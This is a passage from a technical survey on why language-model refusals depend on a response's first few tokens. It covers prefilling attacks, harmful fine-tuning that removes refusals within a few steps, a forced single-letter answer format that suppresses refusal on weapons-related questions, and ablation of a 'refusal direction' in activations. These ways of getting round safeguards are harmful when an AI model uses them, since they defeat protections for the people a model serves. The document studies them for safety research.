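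When a person delays a refusal, the first speaker also has a chance to improve or withdraw the offer. Chat users can usually stop a response partway through, but their reaction to the first sentence can't change the second, so they have to send another message. This removes one reason to delay a refusal, though probably not every reason. The students in Fang and Zhao's study were writing to imaginary people who couldn't interrupt, and they still gave plenty of explanations. The researchers had chosen situations likely to produce explanations, so this is only modest evidence that people keep explaining without a listener.

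The social consequences of refusing may differ too. *Rejecting a robot's offer* (Tisserand and Baldauf-Quilliatre, 2024) examines 95 occasions when visitors to a university library turned down help from Pepper, a humanoid robot. The visitors typically fitted the rejection into whatever else their group was doing. The researchers argue that how they did this shows whether they were applying the human norm that turning down an offer is delicate. *How human library users categorize a robot in a service encounter* describes about 500 encounters with a Pepper robot in a library in Lyon and finds that people didn't follow the usual pattern of conversation with staff. Some treated the robot as a participant, and others treated it as another device.

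People keep some of their usual habits when they refuse a machine. Mortensen (2025), in *Rejecting unsolicited offers in human-robot interaction*, studied a robot that offered people water on a university campus and tried to persuade those who declined. They rarely gave in, but they explained themselves, often by pointing to a bottle or glass they already had.

These studies looked at people refusing machines, but *The rise of chatbots* (2022) looked at chatbots refusing people, as language models do. Across six studies, customers whose service requests had been rejected judged the service less harshly if a chatbot had handled the request than if a person had, because they expected less flexibility from a chatbot. The difference disappeared when the agent apologised with emotion. If users mind a refusal less when it comes from a machine, there is less harm for softening to repair. People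 may not want the softening anyway. In *We Don’t Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues found that 200 online participants rated a robot's direct replies to improper commands as more appropriate and effective than its indirect ones.

People who refuse late in a reply may have decided earlier. Karen may have known that she wasn't coming before she asked which play was on. The recorded calls suggest that the outcome is often predictable early, since a reply that opens with "well" is likely to be a rejection. People often have an early prediction point and a late refusal marker, while models tend to have both early. This comparison gives no reason to think that people spread the decision itself over their reply.

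### Giving the reasons first

The comparison does suggest the hypothesis that a model's refusal may depend less on any one word if it gives its reasons first, because many words then point towards refusing. A model that opens with "I can't" commits to refusing in two or three tokens, and the rest of the response follows from them. If it first explains that the roaster could overheat, that the cut-off prevents fires and that the operator could be hurt, each statement makes instructions less likely to come next, and removing one would leave the others in place.

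Researchers could test this by replacing one part of a refusal at a time and measuring how far *q*, the probability of ending in a refusal, falls. The hypothesis predicts that replacing "I can't" in the first kind of refusal would lower *q* much more than replacing any one of the three reasons in the second kind. With invented numbers, *q* might fall from 0.99 to 0.20 in the first case and only to 0.95 in the second. Li and colleagues' data can't test this because they record where explanations appear, not what would have happened without them. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) comes closer to a test by training models on refusals that contain only the reasons.

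This hypothesis about models does not follow from the human findings. People put off refusals to protect a relationship and give the other person room to respond, and their refusals don't depend on their opening words as a model's might. If Bea had accidentally begun with "Sure", she would still have had to stay near her phone, and she could have corrected herself at once. A model still has the prompt, but it also continues from whatever opening it is given.

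The hypothesis may not hold even for models. The reasons a model gives for refusing may not be independent, because the first makes the others more likely. The outcome might then still depend on a single early token, such as whether the response begins with "Bypassing" or "To". A model can also list the dangers of something and then explain how to do it, so a long explanation doesn't guarantee a refusal. And prefilling could replace the opening before the model has written any reasons. Putting reasons first would help against prefilling only if training also made the model produce them after an opening it did not choose.

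## How much of a refusal depends on its first few tokens?

In the models tested so far, refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of the response. If someone supplies the start of a harmful answer in place of the usual "I cannot", many models continue it when they would otherwise have refused. A 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues brought this evidence together and originated the claim that alignment is shallow, but it covers two small, now old models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B.

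### A refusal opening is almost enough

Qi and colleagues used HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and had GPT-4 judge whether each response was harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the aligned version of Llama-2, began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

They then tested the base models with refusal openings. Without prefilling, base Llama-2 gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions, and base Gemma to 85.4%. Prefilling "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced these rates to 2.1% and 1.0%. Aligned Gemma's rate without prefilling was 2.1%, so those five words made base Gemma about as safe as the aligned model.

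The wording of the opening mattered. "I apologize" alone left both base models at about 14%, presumably because an apology can come before an answer as well as a refusal.

Opening with a refusal is therefore nearly enough to make a response harmless, even in a model not trained to refuse. This doesn't yet show that aligned models rely on the opening. The test also measures harmlessness rather than refusal, so a base model that wrote "I cannot" and then changed the subject would count as safe.

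### Where safety training changed the predictions

To see what alignment had changed, the researchers paired the 330 instructions with harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards removed. In both the Llama and Gemma families, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher over the first few tokens of these answers than over later ones. So once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts the next token much as the base model would.

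Ordinary safety tests can miss this. The probability of a harmful answer is a product of two factors:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer | first token)

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model begins one times the probability that it then completes it, and training can lower either. Suppose model A begins a harmful answer with probability 0.01 and then completes it with probability 0.9, while model B begins one with probability 0.1 and then completes it with probability 0.09. Both give the harmful answer 0.9% of the time, so they score the same on a test made up only of harmful questions. But if someone else supplies the first token, A completes the answer 90% of the time and B only 9%. These numbers are invented, but Qi and colleagues claim that real models resemble A.

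### Supplying the start of a harmful answer

Qi and colleagues tested this directly by prefilling, which meant giving Llama-2-7B-Chat the first few tokens of each harmful answer and letting it continue. Without prefilling, almost none of its responses were harmful. The share of harmful responses rose to 42.1% with 5 tokens supplied, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

Most of the increase in harmful responses comes from the first five tokens, and the last 20 add less than one percentage point. The first five tokens lowered the average of *q*, the probability that the finished response is a refusal, from close to 1 to at most 0.58. The true value is probably lower, since some of the harmless responses may have been vague or off-topic rather than refusals.

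However, a harmful prefill both removes the refusal opening and adds harmful text, which makes more harmful text likely to follow. The test can't separate these effects. A model can also fail the test badly and still refuse reliably in ordinary use.

A model can also skip the refusal opening without prefilling. When the researchers sampled responses under many settings, they obtained harmful answers to 54.9% of the HEx-PHI instructions. They attribute this to samples that happened not to begin with the refusal opening. Some attacks search for text to add to a prompt that will make an agreeable first phrase more likely. These attacks often succeed even though they target only that phrase, which also suggests that the opening matters.

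### Six steps of fine-tuning

Further training can remove refusals quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The updates changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens much more than for later ones.

That could be a side effect, so the researchers also tried fine-tuning with the early tokens protected. In normal fine-tuning, each token in the training text pulls the model towards predicting it. In the protected version, the pull weakens once the model favours a token more than it originally did. If *r* is the token's new probability divided by its original one, the pull is multiplied by

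w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. When a token has become ten times as likely as it was before training, its influence on training falls to 48% in the first position, 2% in the next four and 89% after that. Training can therefore change the model's later predictions almost freely, but can't easily change its opening.

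With this protection, Llama-2 gave harmful responses to 4.6% of instructions after fine-tuning on the harmful examples, compared with 88.9% without it. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The protection also helped when the fine-tuning task was harmless. Training Llama-2 to summarise chat conversations raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4% without the protection, but only to 3.2% with it. The model learned to summarise nearly as well either way, so the protection hadn't simply stopped it from learning. On mathematics problems, however, accuracy reached 37.4% with the protection and 41.7% without it.

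This is better evidence than the divergence curves because the researchers intervened at particular positions and the refusals survived. It applies to responses that the model begins itself. Protecting the model's own opening probably would not help when somebody else starts the response.

### Longer prefills

*Any-Depth Alignment*, published in October 2025, extended the prefilling test to much longer prefills. To get long harmful answers, its researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests. The answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They cut these answers off at various depths, had other models continue them, and searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases such as "I cannot".

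On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, supplying 25 tokens reduced refusal from about 100% to below 10% in most of the unmodified models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but still refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. With 500 tokens supplied, Gemma 2 9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of requests, depending on the test set.

These results look worse than those from 2024, when 43% of Llama-2's responses were still harmless after 40 tokens. But the two figures are not directly comparable, and part of the difference may come from the scoring. A search for stock phrases in the next 50 tokens misses a model that refuses later or drifts into harmless generalities, while Qi and colleagues' judge assessed whether the output was harmful.

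A model that continues a harmful answer may still represent the harm internally. For the same Gemma model at the same depth of 500 tokens, a probe on the re-inserted assistant header flagged at least 99.7% of the harmful answers on every test set, although almost none of this information showed in what the model wrote next. The depth tests therefore locate a weakness in behaviour, but they can't show where a model recognises harm or establish that it fails to.

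### Prefilling in 2026

Some users can no longer run this kind of test. In 2025, Anthropic recommended prefilling for controlling the format of a response, though it was available only with extended thinking switched off. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.6 onwards no longer support prefilling, and a request that ends in a partly written response returns an error. Earlier models still support it.

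Anthropic says it removed prefilling because newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of it unnecessary. One of the old uses it lists was getting around unwarranted refusals. The change removes the easiest way to supply the start of a response, but it doesn't make the model less sensitive to a supplied start. Anthropic still measures this sensitivity, and reports in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 that the model is slightly more susceptible to prefilling than Sonnet 4.6.

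Developers of open-weight models can't disable prefilling, because whoever downloads a model controls the software that runs it. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 of these models and found all of them vulnerable. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones.

In their tests on six recent models, a generic agreeable opening with nothing in it about the request worked for only 19.6% of requests on average, even though the researchers counted a success if any of five versions worked. This figure can't be compared with Qi and colleagues' 42.1%, because their strict criterion required two automated judges to both rate the response as substantial help. Still, if refusal in these models depended only on the opening words, such an opening should have worked far more often. This complicates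 the 2024 findings, since the content of a prefill seems to matter as well as the absence of "I cannot".

### The first token as a measure of refusal

Because refusals open so predictably, researchers often use the probability of a single first token as a proxy for refusal, which saves them from generating and judging whole responses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested this proxy on tens of thousands of answers to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, 99.5% of refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of other responses. In Qwen3-8B, 94.4% of refusals began with "I" or "As", compared with 0.8% of other responses.

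The proxy is less reliable for inferring a refusal from the first token, because refusals were rare. Qwen refused 375 times and answered 28,969 times. By these percentages, about 354 refusals began with one of the two tokens, but so did about 232 answers. Treating every such opening as a refusal would therefore be wrong about 40% of the time. For Llama, which refused more often, the error rate would be about 13%.

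The researchers also identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and a response containing that phrase is quite likely to begin with "I". Both the search and the proxy would have missed a refusal that only gave reasons. Proxies can also go out of date. One based on "Sorry" would have worked for many models from early 2024 but would miss nearly all refusals by the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models, which have mostly stopped apologising.

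Kainan and Zychlinski avoided this problem because their classifier doesn't rely on any one token. It worked even for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, where they could see only the 20 most probable tokens. But some harmless requests were also grouped with the refusals. Most of these had something missing, such as an instruction to translate "the sentence below" with no sentence included. The first-token probabilities apparently indicate that the model is about to say it can't help, whatever the reason, so they are a poor measure of whether it has detected harm.

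### When the answer is a single letter

Epifantsev and colleagues used this proxy to study what happens when a model's whole answer has to fit into its first token. Their questions came from WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test knowledge useful for making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. They asked the models each question in two forms. In the open form, they removed the four options and let the model write several free-form answers. In the multiple-choice form, they told the model to reply with only one letter.

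The models almost never refused in the multiple-choice form, even on questions that Llama refused in most of its open attempts. They also chose the right letter about as often on those questions as on ones they never refused. Llama would therefore indicate by letter information that it usually declined to write out.

The drop in refusals came mainly from the instruction to reply with only a letter, not from the options themselves. The researchers took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in the open form but answered correctly in the multiple-choice form. When they gave it the question and options with no instruction, the refusal token "I" had a probability of about 0.5. Telling the model that this was a multiple-choice question left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding the instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct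 letter to about 0.75. The effect was similar for three wordings of the instruction, and whether it was in the system prompt or the user's message.

The instruction ruled out any response with a refusal opening, and the model followed it, although the software would still have let it write "I". Prefilling also avoids a refusal opening by supplying other text, but here the model writes its own first token. A one-letter answer has no second token at which the model could reconsider.

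A more charitable explanation is that the model treats the prompt as an exam question and a one-letter answer as less harmful than a written explanation. That would often be right, since the person asking already has the four options. The behavioural results can't distinguish this explanation from a failure of the safeguard.

The researchers also measured how closely Llama's activations pointed along the refusal direction, a direction that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. Harmless requests scored about 0.03 and plainly harmful ones about 0.34. The questions that Llama usually refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 in the open form, but less than 0.04 in the multiple-choice form. So the refusal signal was nearly absent in the multiple-choice form, at least at the layer and position they examined. This doesn't measure whether the model recognised harm, because the direction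 comes from comparing refused with answered requests.

Attention heads are components that carry information between tokens. Switching off the ten that contributed most to the answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised that of "I" from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed little. This supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the rise in "I" is small compared with its probability of 0.5 in Llama without the instruction. In Qwen, the probability of the refusal token did not recover at all.

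## Why does training put the refusal at the start?

Training mostly changes the opening of a response because the opening usually determines whether the response will be harmful, and because training rarely includes responses that begin harmfully and then refuse. Several papers formalize both explanations mathematically, under assumptions that real models only partly meet.

Developers teach refusal mainly through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In RLHF, the model writes its own responses, a second model called a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Qi and colleagues point out that neither method gives a model much practice at refusing after it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example refusals put the refusal first,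 since it would be strange to begin a harmful answer and then decline. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so the reward model can almost never penalise what follows such a beginning.

Making refusal openings more likely is also an easy shortcut for training, since the base model already continues most of them harmlessly. But this explanation leaves open whether more training of the same kind would eventually change how the model predicts later tokens.

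### How the outcome directs training

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a mathematical argument that it would not. Young considers training that minimises

λ × (expected harm) + D(trained ‖ base)

Harm is a score from 0 to 1 for the finished response, and λ sets how heavily it counts. The KL divergence keeps the trained model close to the base model.

Let h_t be the expected harm after the first *t* tokens, averaged over all the ways the model might continue. If refusals score 0 and all other responses score 1, h_t is simply 1 − *q*(*t*), where *q*(*t*) is the probability that the response ends as a refusal. Each new token changes the expected harm by

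Δ_t = h_t − h_(t−1)

This change averages zero over the possible next tokens, because h_(t−1) is already the average of what they lead to. Young defines the harm information at position *t* as the average squared change:

I_t = E[Δ_t²]

Here E is the average over the model's own responses. The changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so the I_t add up to the total variance of harm. Harm information therefore measures how much of the uncertainty about harm each position resolves.

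The next step concerns the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment that training makes to the model's weights. A standard result in reinforcement learning is that the gradient of expected harm is the average of harm multiplied by ∇ log P(response). The symbol ∇ log P stands for the change in weights that would most increase the log-probability of the text, and for a whole response it is the sum of one such term per token. Young writes harm as its average plus all the changes Δ, then multiplies out. Most of the products average zero:

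- A change at an earlier token is already fixed when the model draws token *t*, and the term for token *t* averages zero.
- A change at a later token averages zero whichever token the model draws at *t*.

Only the change at *t* itself is left, which gives Young's gradient theorem:

∇ E[harm] = Σ_t E[ Cov( h_t , ∇ log P(y_t | y_<t) ) ]

In this formula, y_t is the token at position *t*, y_<t is the text before it, and Cov is the covariance, which measures whether two quantities vary together. If expected harm is the same whichever token the model writes at a position, the covariance is zero and that position contributes nothing to training.

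The harm horizon is Young's term for the smallest number of opening tokens that fully determines the harm score. Past the horizon, the harm information I_t is zero, so the gradient is also zero. Positions with a little harm information get a weak gradient, because the gradient's size is at most proportional to the square root of I_t, assuming a limit on how sensitive the token probabilities are to the weights.

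### An example with numbers

Suppose a model refuses at the start of its response with probability 0.9, and every response that opens by complying is harmful. Before the response begins, expected harm is 0.1. Refusing lowers it to 0, a change of −0.1, and complying raises it to 1, a change of +0.9.

I_1 = 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

The total variance of harm is also 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9), so the first token accounts for all of it, leaving none for later positions.

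If half of complying responses switch to a refusal at token 20, which makes them harmless, expected harm starts at 0.05 and rises only to 0.5 once the model begins to comply.

I_1 = 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.0225

I_20 = 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025

Token 20 now carries slightly more information about harm than the opening does, but it matters in only one response in ten. Training would make the model switch to refusing partway through a response more often.

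A model that turns back half the time is unrealistic, and the result changes sharply if the model rarely turns back. We can measure the pull on each choice by how fast expected harm falls as the log-odds of the safer option rise. (The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)].) If only one complying response in 1,000 turns back, the pull at token 20 is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.0001. The pull at the opening is about 0.09, 900 times as strong, so training does very little to teach a model to turn back if it rarely does so already.

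### Moving the point where the outcome is settled

If Young is right, training should change whichever tokens settle the outcome, even if they aren't the first ones. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write an assessment of the user's intent, then a decision such as "REFUSE" or "COMPLY", and only then a reply. The KL divergence between each trained model and the same model before this training, given the same instructions, was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. The decision largely settled the outcome, since forcing it to "REFUSE" produced a safe reply every time, even before this training.

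This result fits the theory but is a weak test of it. In one version of the method, the reward depended only on whether the decision was correct and a reply followed, so training was unlikely to change the reply much. Ma and colleagues describe the pattern as a consequence of their design.

Mathematics is a more independent check, because a solution can go wrong at many points. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematical reasoning, measuring the change at each token position with a symmetric relative of KL divergence. More than 83% of positions showed almost no change with one training method, and more than 98% with another. The changes were largest on average near the start of a solution and rose slightly again near the end, but individual solutions had large changes scattered throughout. When the researchers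 inserted a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions, accuracy rose towards that of the trained model.

Reinforcement learning can therefore change later tokens when they affect the reward. Refusals may be an extreme case because so much depends on how the response opens.

### Is a shallow refusal really optimal?

Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the usual training objective, so better optimisation or more data would not deepen it. That conclusion holds only if the harm horizon is exact. The theorem doesn't show where the horizon lies in real models. A language model also gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a response can in principle switch to a refusal at any point.

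The model that exactly minimizes the objective multiplies the base model's odds of a harmless outcome over a harmful one by e^λ wherever both are still possible. Base Llama-2 gave harmful responses to 68.6% of Qi and colleagues' test instructions. Cutting that to 1% takes a λ of about 5.4. If a harmful response from the base model had a 0.001 chance of turning harmless at token 20, the same λ would raise that chance to about 0.18.

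A perfectly optimised model would therefore recover fairly often. Trained models recover less often because training pushes them only weakly towards recovery, and this push weakens further as they learn to refuse at the start. So the rarity of harmful beginnings and recoveries probably explains much of what Young attributes to a strict horizon.

The value of 5.4 is also hard to reconcile with another assumption, that the trained model stays close to the base model. Young uses an approximation that relies on this assumption to show that for small λ, the KL divergence at each position is at most of the order of λ² × I_t, which would explain why researchers measure most of the divergence in the first few tokens. But a model that goes from mostly complying to almost always refusing is not close to the base model. The gradient theorem doesn't depend on λ being small.

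The same approximation gives each position its own parameters, whereas real models use the same weights at every position. Training the opening can therefore change later predictions as a side effect. Young shows in an appendix that past the harm horizon, these side effects are unrelated to harm. Young predicts that an aligned model's late predictions will differ from the base model's without making recovery more likely. If so, KL divergence late in a response is poor evidence of deep alignment. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), for example, cites high divergence throughout the response as evidence that its safety training method for reasoning models works at depth. Researchers would also have to measure how often such a model recovers.

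This part of the proof again needs an exact horizon. Where recovery is still possible, training a model to refuse at the first token might also make it more likely to refuse at the fiftieth. The prefilling results suggest that this effect is too weak to protect most models, but it needs to be tested by experiment.

### What the reward model can see

Young's harm score is fixed and known, but in practice developers estimate harm with a reward model, which may have its own horizon. If its score depends mainly on a response's opening, later tokens will get little training even when they make the response more harmful.

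In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025, a different group from the Qi and colleagues cited above) tested how much of a response a reward model needs in training. They took pairs of responses in which one was preferred, cut both to the same fraction of their length, and trained reward models on what was left. They tested the models on RewardBench, a standard set of such comparisons. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

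| Training data | Overall: full responses | Overall: first half | Overall: first quarter | Safety: full responses | Safety: first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 69.9 | 82.2 | 80.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 63.6 | 74.2 | 67.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 55.6 | 67.3 | 60.8 |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1 | 70.6 | 67.1 | 79.1 | 75.9 |

The first half of each response was about as useful as the whole response, and more useful for RLHFlow. The pattern also held for SHP, so it isn't just a product of text written by language models. With only the first quarter, accuracy fell on every dataset, but in three of the four it fell less on the safety comparisons than overall.

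The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model on such pairs without a separate reward model. Training on half-length responses raised Llama-3.1-8B's length-adjusted win rate against a standard competitor from 21.5% to 25.2%, about the same as training on full responses (24.9%). Training on the first quarter did not improve the win rate (21.1%).

The signal in these data is shallow only in a loose sense, since a quarter of a long response can be a hundred tokens or more. The experiments also show that the beginning of a response is enough to predict most preferences, but a reward model trained on whole responses may still use the rest. Qi, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge they have no strong theory of why the signal comes early. For refusals, one plausible reason is that "I cannot" is easy to recognise and nearly always means that the rest of the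 response is harmless.

### Paying the model to recover

Young's remedy is to change the training objective by adding a penalty at every position for giving too little probability to recovery tokens, which are tokens such as "Sorry" that could begin a return to refusal. The developer supplies the harmful beginnings to which the penalty applies, so the model doesn't need to write them.

At position *t*, the penalty has weight β = μγ^(t−1), where μ is its overall strength and γ, at most 1, makes it weaker with depth. Past the harm horizon, the choice of token no longer affects the harm score, so the best prediction only has to balance the penalty against the KL divergence from the base model. The solution multiplies the base model's probability for every recovery token by e^β and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the base model gives recovery tokens a total probability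 of *p*₀, the trained model gives them *p**, where

ln[*p** / (1 − *p**)] = ln[*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)] + β

The penalty thus shifts the log-odds of recovery by β. If the base probability is 0.001, the odds are 1 to 999. A β of 5 multiplies them by about 148, which raises the probability to about 0.13. The KL divergence at that position is about 0.51.

If the probability of a recovery token stayed at 0.13 for 20 tokens, the model would produce at least one about 94% of the time, compared with 2% at the base probability. But the model might still not refuse, because "I" can begin a refusal or almost any other sentence, and a model could write "Sorry" and then carry on with the harmful answer.

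The base probability may also be far below 0.001 deep inside a harmful answer. If it is one in a million, raising it to one half takes a β of about 13.8. Discounting makes this harder. With μ = 5 and γ = 0.99, β falls to about 1.85 at token 100, where a base probability of 0.001 would rise only to about 0.006. Without discounting, the penalty is equally strong at every depth, but the total divergence from the base model keeps growing with the length of the response. Young expects the model to lose some fluency or knowledge as a result.

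The formula also assumes that a harmful beginning is as common in the model's own responses as in the data the developer supplies. The KL term averages over the model's own responses, so if the model would almost never write that beginning, changing what follows it adds almost nothing to the term. Young shows that β should then be multiplied by the ratio of the beginning's frequency in the supplied data to its frequency in the model's responses. A beginning ten times as common in the supplied data gets ten times the shift, so a modest penalty could in theory have a large effect where the usual training has the least. It is an open question whether a real model, with limited capacity and shared weights, can learn this for many different harmful beginnings.

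### Predictable continuations

The gradient theorem covers training on responses the model writes itself. Supervised fine-tuning and the usual form of DPO use text prepared in advance. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why these methods put the refusal at the start. "Autoregressive consistency" is the paper's term for a model's tendency to continue a response the way it began. After "I cannot help with", the base model is already likely to continue the refusal, so training on the later tokens of an example refusal changes the model little.

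In imitation training, the gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. This size is 0.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1, but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove that if every token after some point has a probability close to 1, the gradients there are small, both for imitation and for DPO. Small gradients barely change these predictions, so the gradients stay small over a limited number of training steps.

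Real continuations are much less certain than the proof requires. In tests on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, the average next-token probability in the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B rose sharply over the first few positions and then levelled off at only about 0.5. The average pull there is still 0.5, and a long refusal has many more late tokens than early ones.

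Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would work equally well. This is reasonable, and it suggests that much of the remaining pull on late tokens is toward particular wordings. *Sparse but Critical* found a similar result in mathematics, where imitation training changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did. It also found that one form of reinforcement learning overrode predictions the base model had been confident about, so training can change even predictable tokens.

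DPO is also a partial exception to the idea that training never includes harmful beginnings, because the rejected response in a pair is often a harmful answer. DPO makes text deep inside that answer less likely, but it doesn't train the model to switch from there to a refusal.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues propose in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that the training signal weakens as the response goes on. They argue that early tokens get stronger gradients because they depend on less preceding text and influence everything that follows. This argument is less convincing for modern models, which process all the tokens of a training example in parallel and can draw on any earlier token directly. The paper defines a measure of gradient size at each position, but its main results are about differences between the finished models.

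One of these results is a count of "base-favoured" tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. Among roughly the 100 most probable candidates at each position, Bach and colleagues found about 45 such tokens early in responses to harmful requests and 35 later on, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless requests. They interpret the later ones as places where safety training was incomplete. But a high count is at least as much a sign of change, because the count would be zero if training had left a prediction unchanged. The base model also came from a different release (Llama 3.1) than the aligned model (Llama 3).

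Their intervention is more informative. When they penalised tokens the base model favoured as the model wrote, the success rate of prefilling with four harmful tokens fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The penalty amplifies the differences training made between the models, so some of those differences probably favoured safety even after the opening. This is some evidence against a strict horizon at the first few tokens, though four tokens may not have been enough to pass it.

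The wording of the training examples may add to the concentration of refusal at the start. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) analyses the effect of repeated openings on the first token. If all the example refusals begin with the same token, they push the model towards a single target, whereas four equally common first tokens would give it four targets. The paper conjectures that repeated openings help to create the refusal direction in a model's activations. Varying the openings wouldn't by itself teach a model to refuse later, because the examples would still refuse at the start.

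### Why depth alone is the wrong measure

A shallow refusal acts on only a few tokens, and Lyu and colleagues found a problem with trying to fix this by making it act on more. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B partial responses that began as refusals but contained a short harmful passage further on. In most cases the models went on to produce harmful output, and this could happen even after a long refusal.

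Autoregressive consistency would explain this, since the model continues the most recent direction of the text as readily as it would have continued the refusal. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats refusal as a state that a well-aligned model enters and never leaves. The two models did not stay in that state when someone else supplied part of the text. Refusals they write entirely themselves may still be very stable, and the harm horizon also describes only text that the model writes itself.

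The finding also bears on whether a refusal is harder to overturn when many words support it. In these tests, a short passage placed after a long refusal often overturned it. The experiment didn't compare refusals that open with "I cannot" with refusals that give their reasons first, so giving reasons first might still help. But counting the refusal tokens a model has produced, or measuring how far into a response training has changed its predictions, can't show whether the model would return to refusing after harmful text at an arbitrary point.

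## What can be read inside a model before its first word?

Before a model writes its first token, researchers can usually predict from its activations whether it will refuse, and they can often change the outcome by altering those activations. Most of the detailed experiments use open-weight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial models.

### The refusal direction

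A model's activations at one layer and position are a list of a few thousand numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If harmful requests tend to produce points in one region and harmless requests in another, the arrow from the centre of the harmless group to the centre of the harmful group gives a direction that separates them.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed such arrows for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the template tokens, which come between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the response. If x(i, l) is the activation at position *i* and layer *l*, the direction there is

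r(i, l) = mean of x(i, l) over harmful instructions − mean of x(i, l) over harmless instructions

This gives one candidate for each combination of position and layer. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on another 64 instructions while changing other behaviour as little as possible.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The refusal direction is their difference, (4, 0). Adding it to an activation raises the first number by 4. Removing it sets the first number to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

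The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and answered nearly all of 100 harmless ones. Removing the direction largely stopped them from refusing the harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse the harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Nothing in the request suggested danger, so the explanation in a refusal may have little to do with its cause.

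Removing the direction did little other damage. Llama-3 70B's score on a general knowledge test fell from 79.9% to 79.8%. The Llama-2 models fit the account less well. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of a separate set of 159 harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 22.6% when it had the default one.

Arditi and colleagues warned that they didn't know what the direction represents. They called it a refusal direction because of its effect, but it might stand for "harm" or "danger". They computed it at the end of the prompt but removed or added it at every position, including the response tokens. Their interventions therefore show that refusal depends on this direction, but not whether it does so before the first word.

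### More than one direction

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that are beyond their abilities, or that treat them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refused request, including several kinds of harmful request. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

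Adding any of the directions had a similar effect on how often a model refused, but the content of the refusals depended on which direction was added. The direction from requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it isn't human, while the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. The refusal rates were similar partly because they were close to the maximum. At the strength used for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones, which left little room for differences.

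Removing the directions revealed larger differences. On a pool of harmful prompts from all the categories, removing the general safety direction turned 12.5% of refusals into non-refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama 3 and 1.8% in Gemma 2. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%, respectively.

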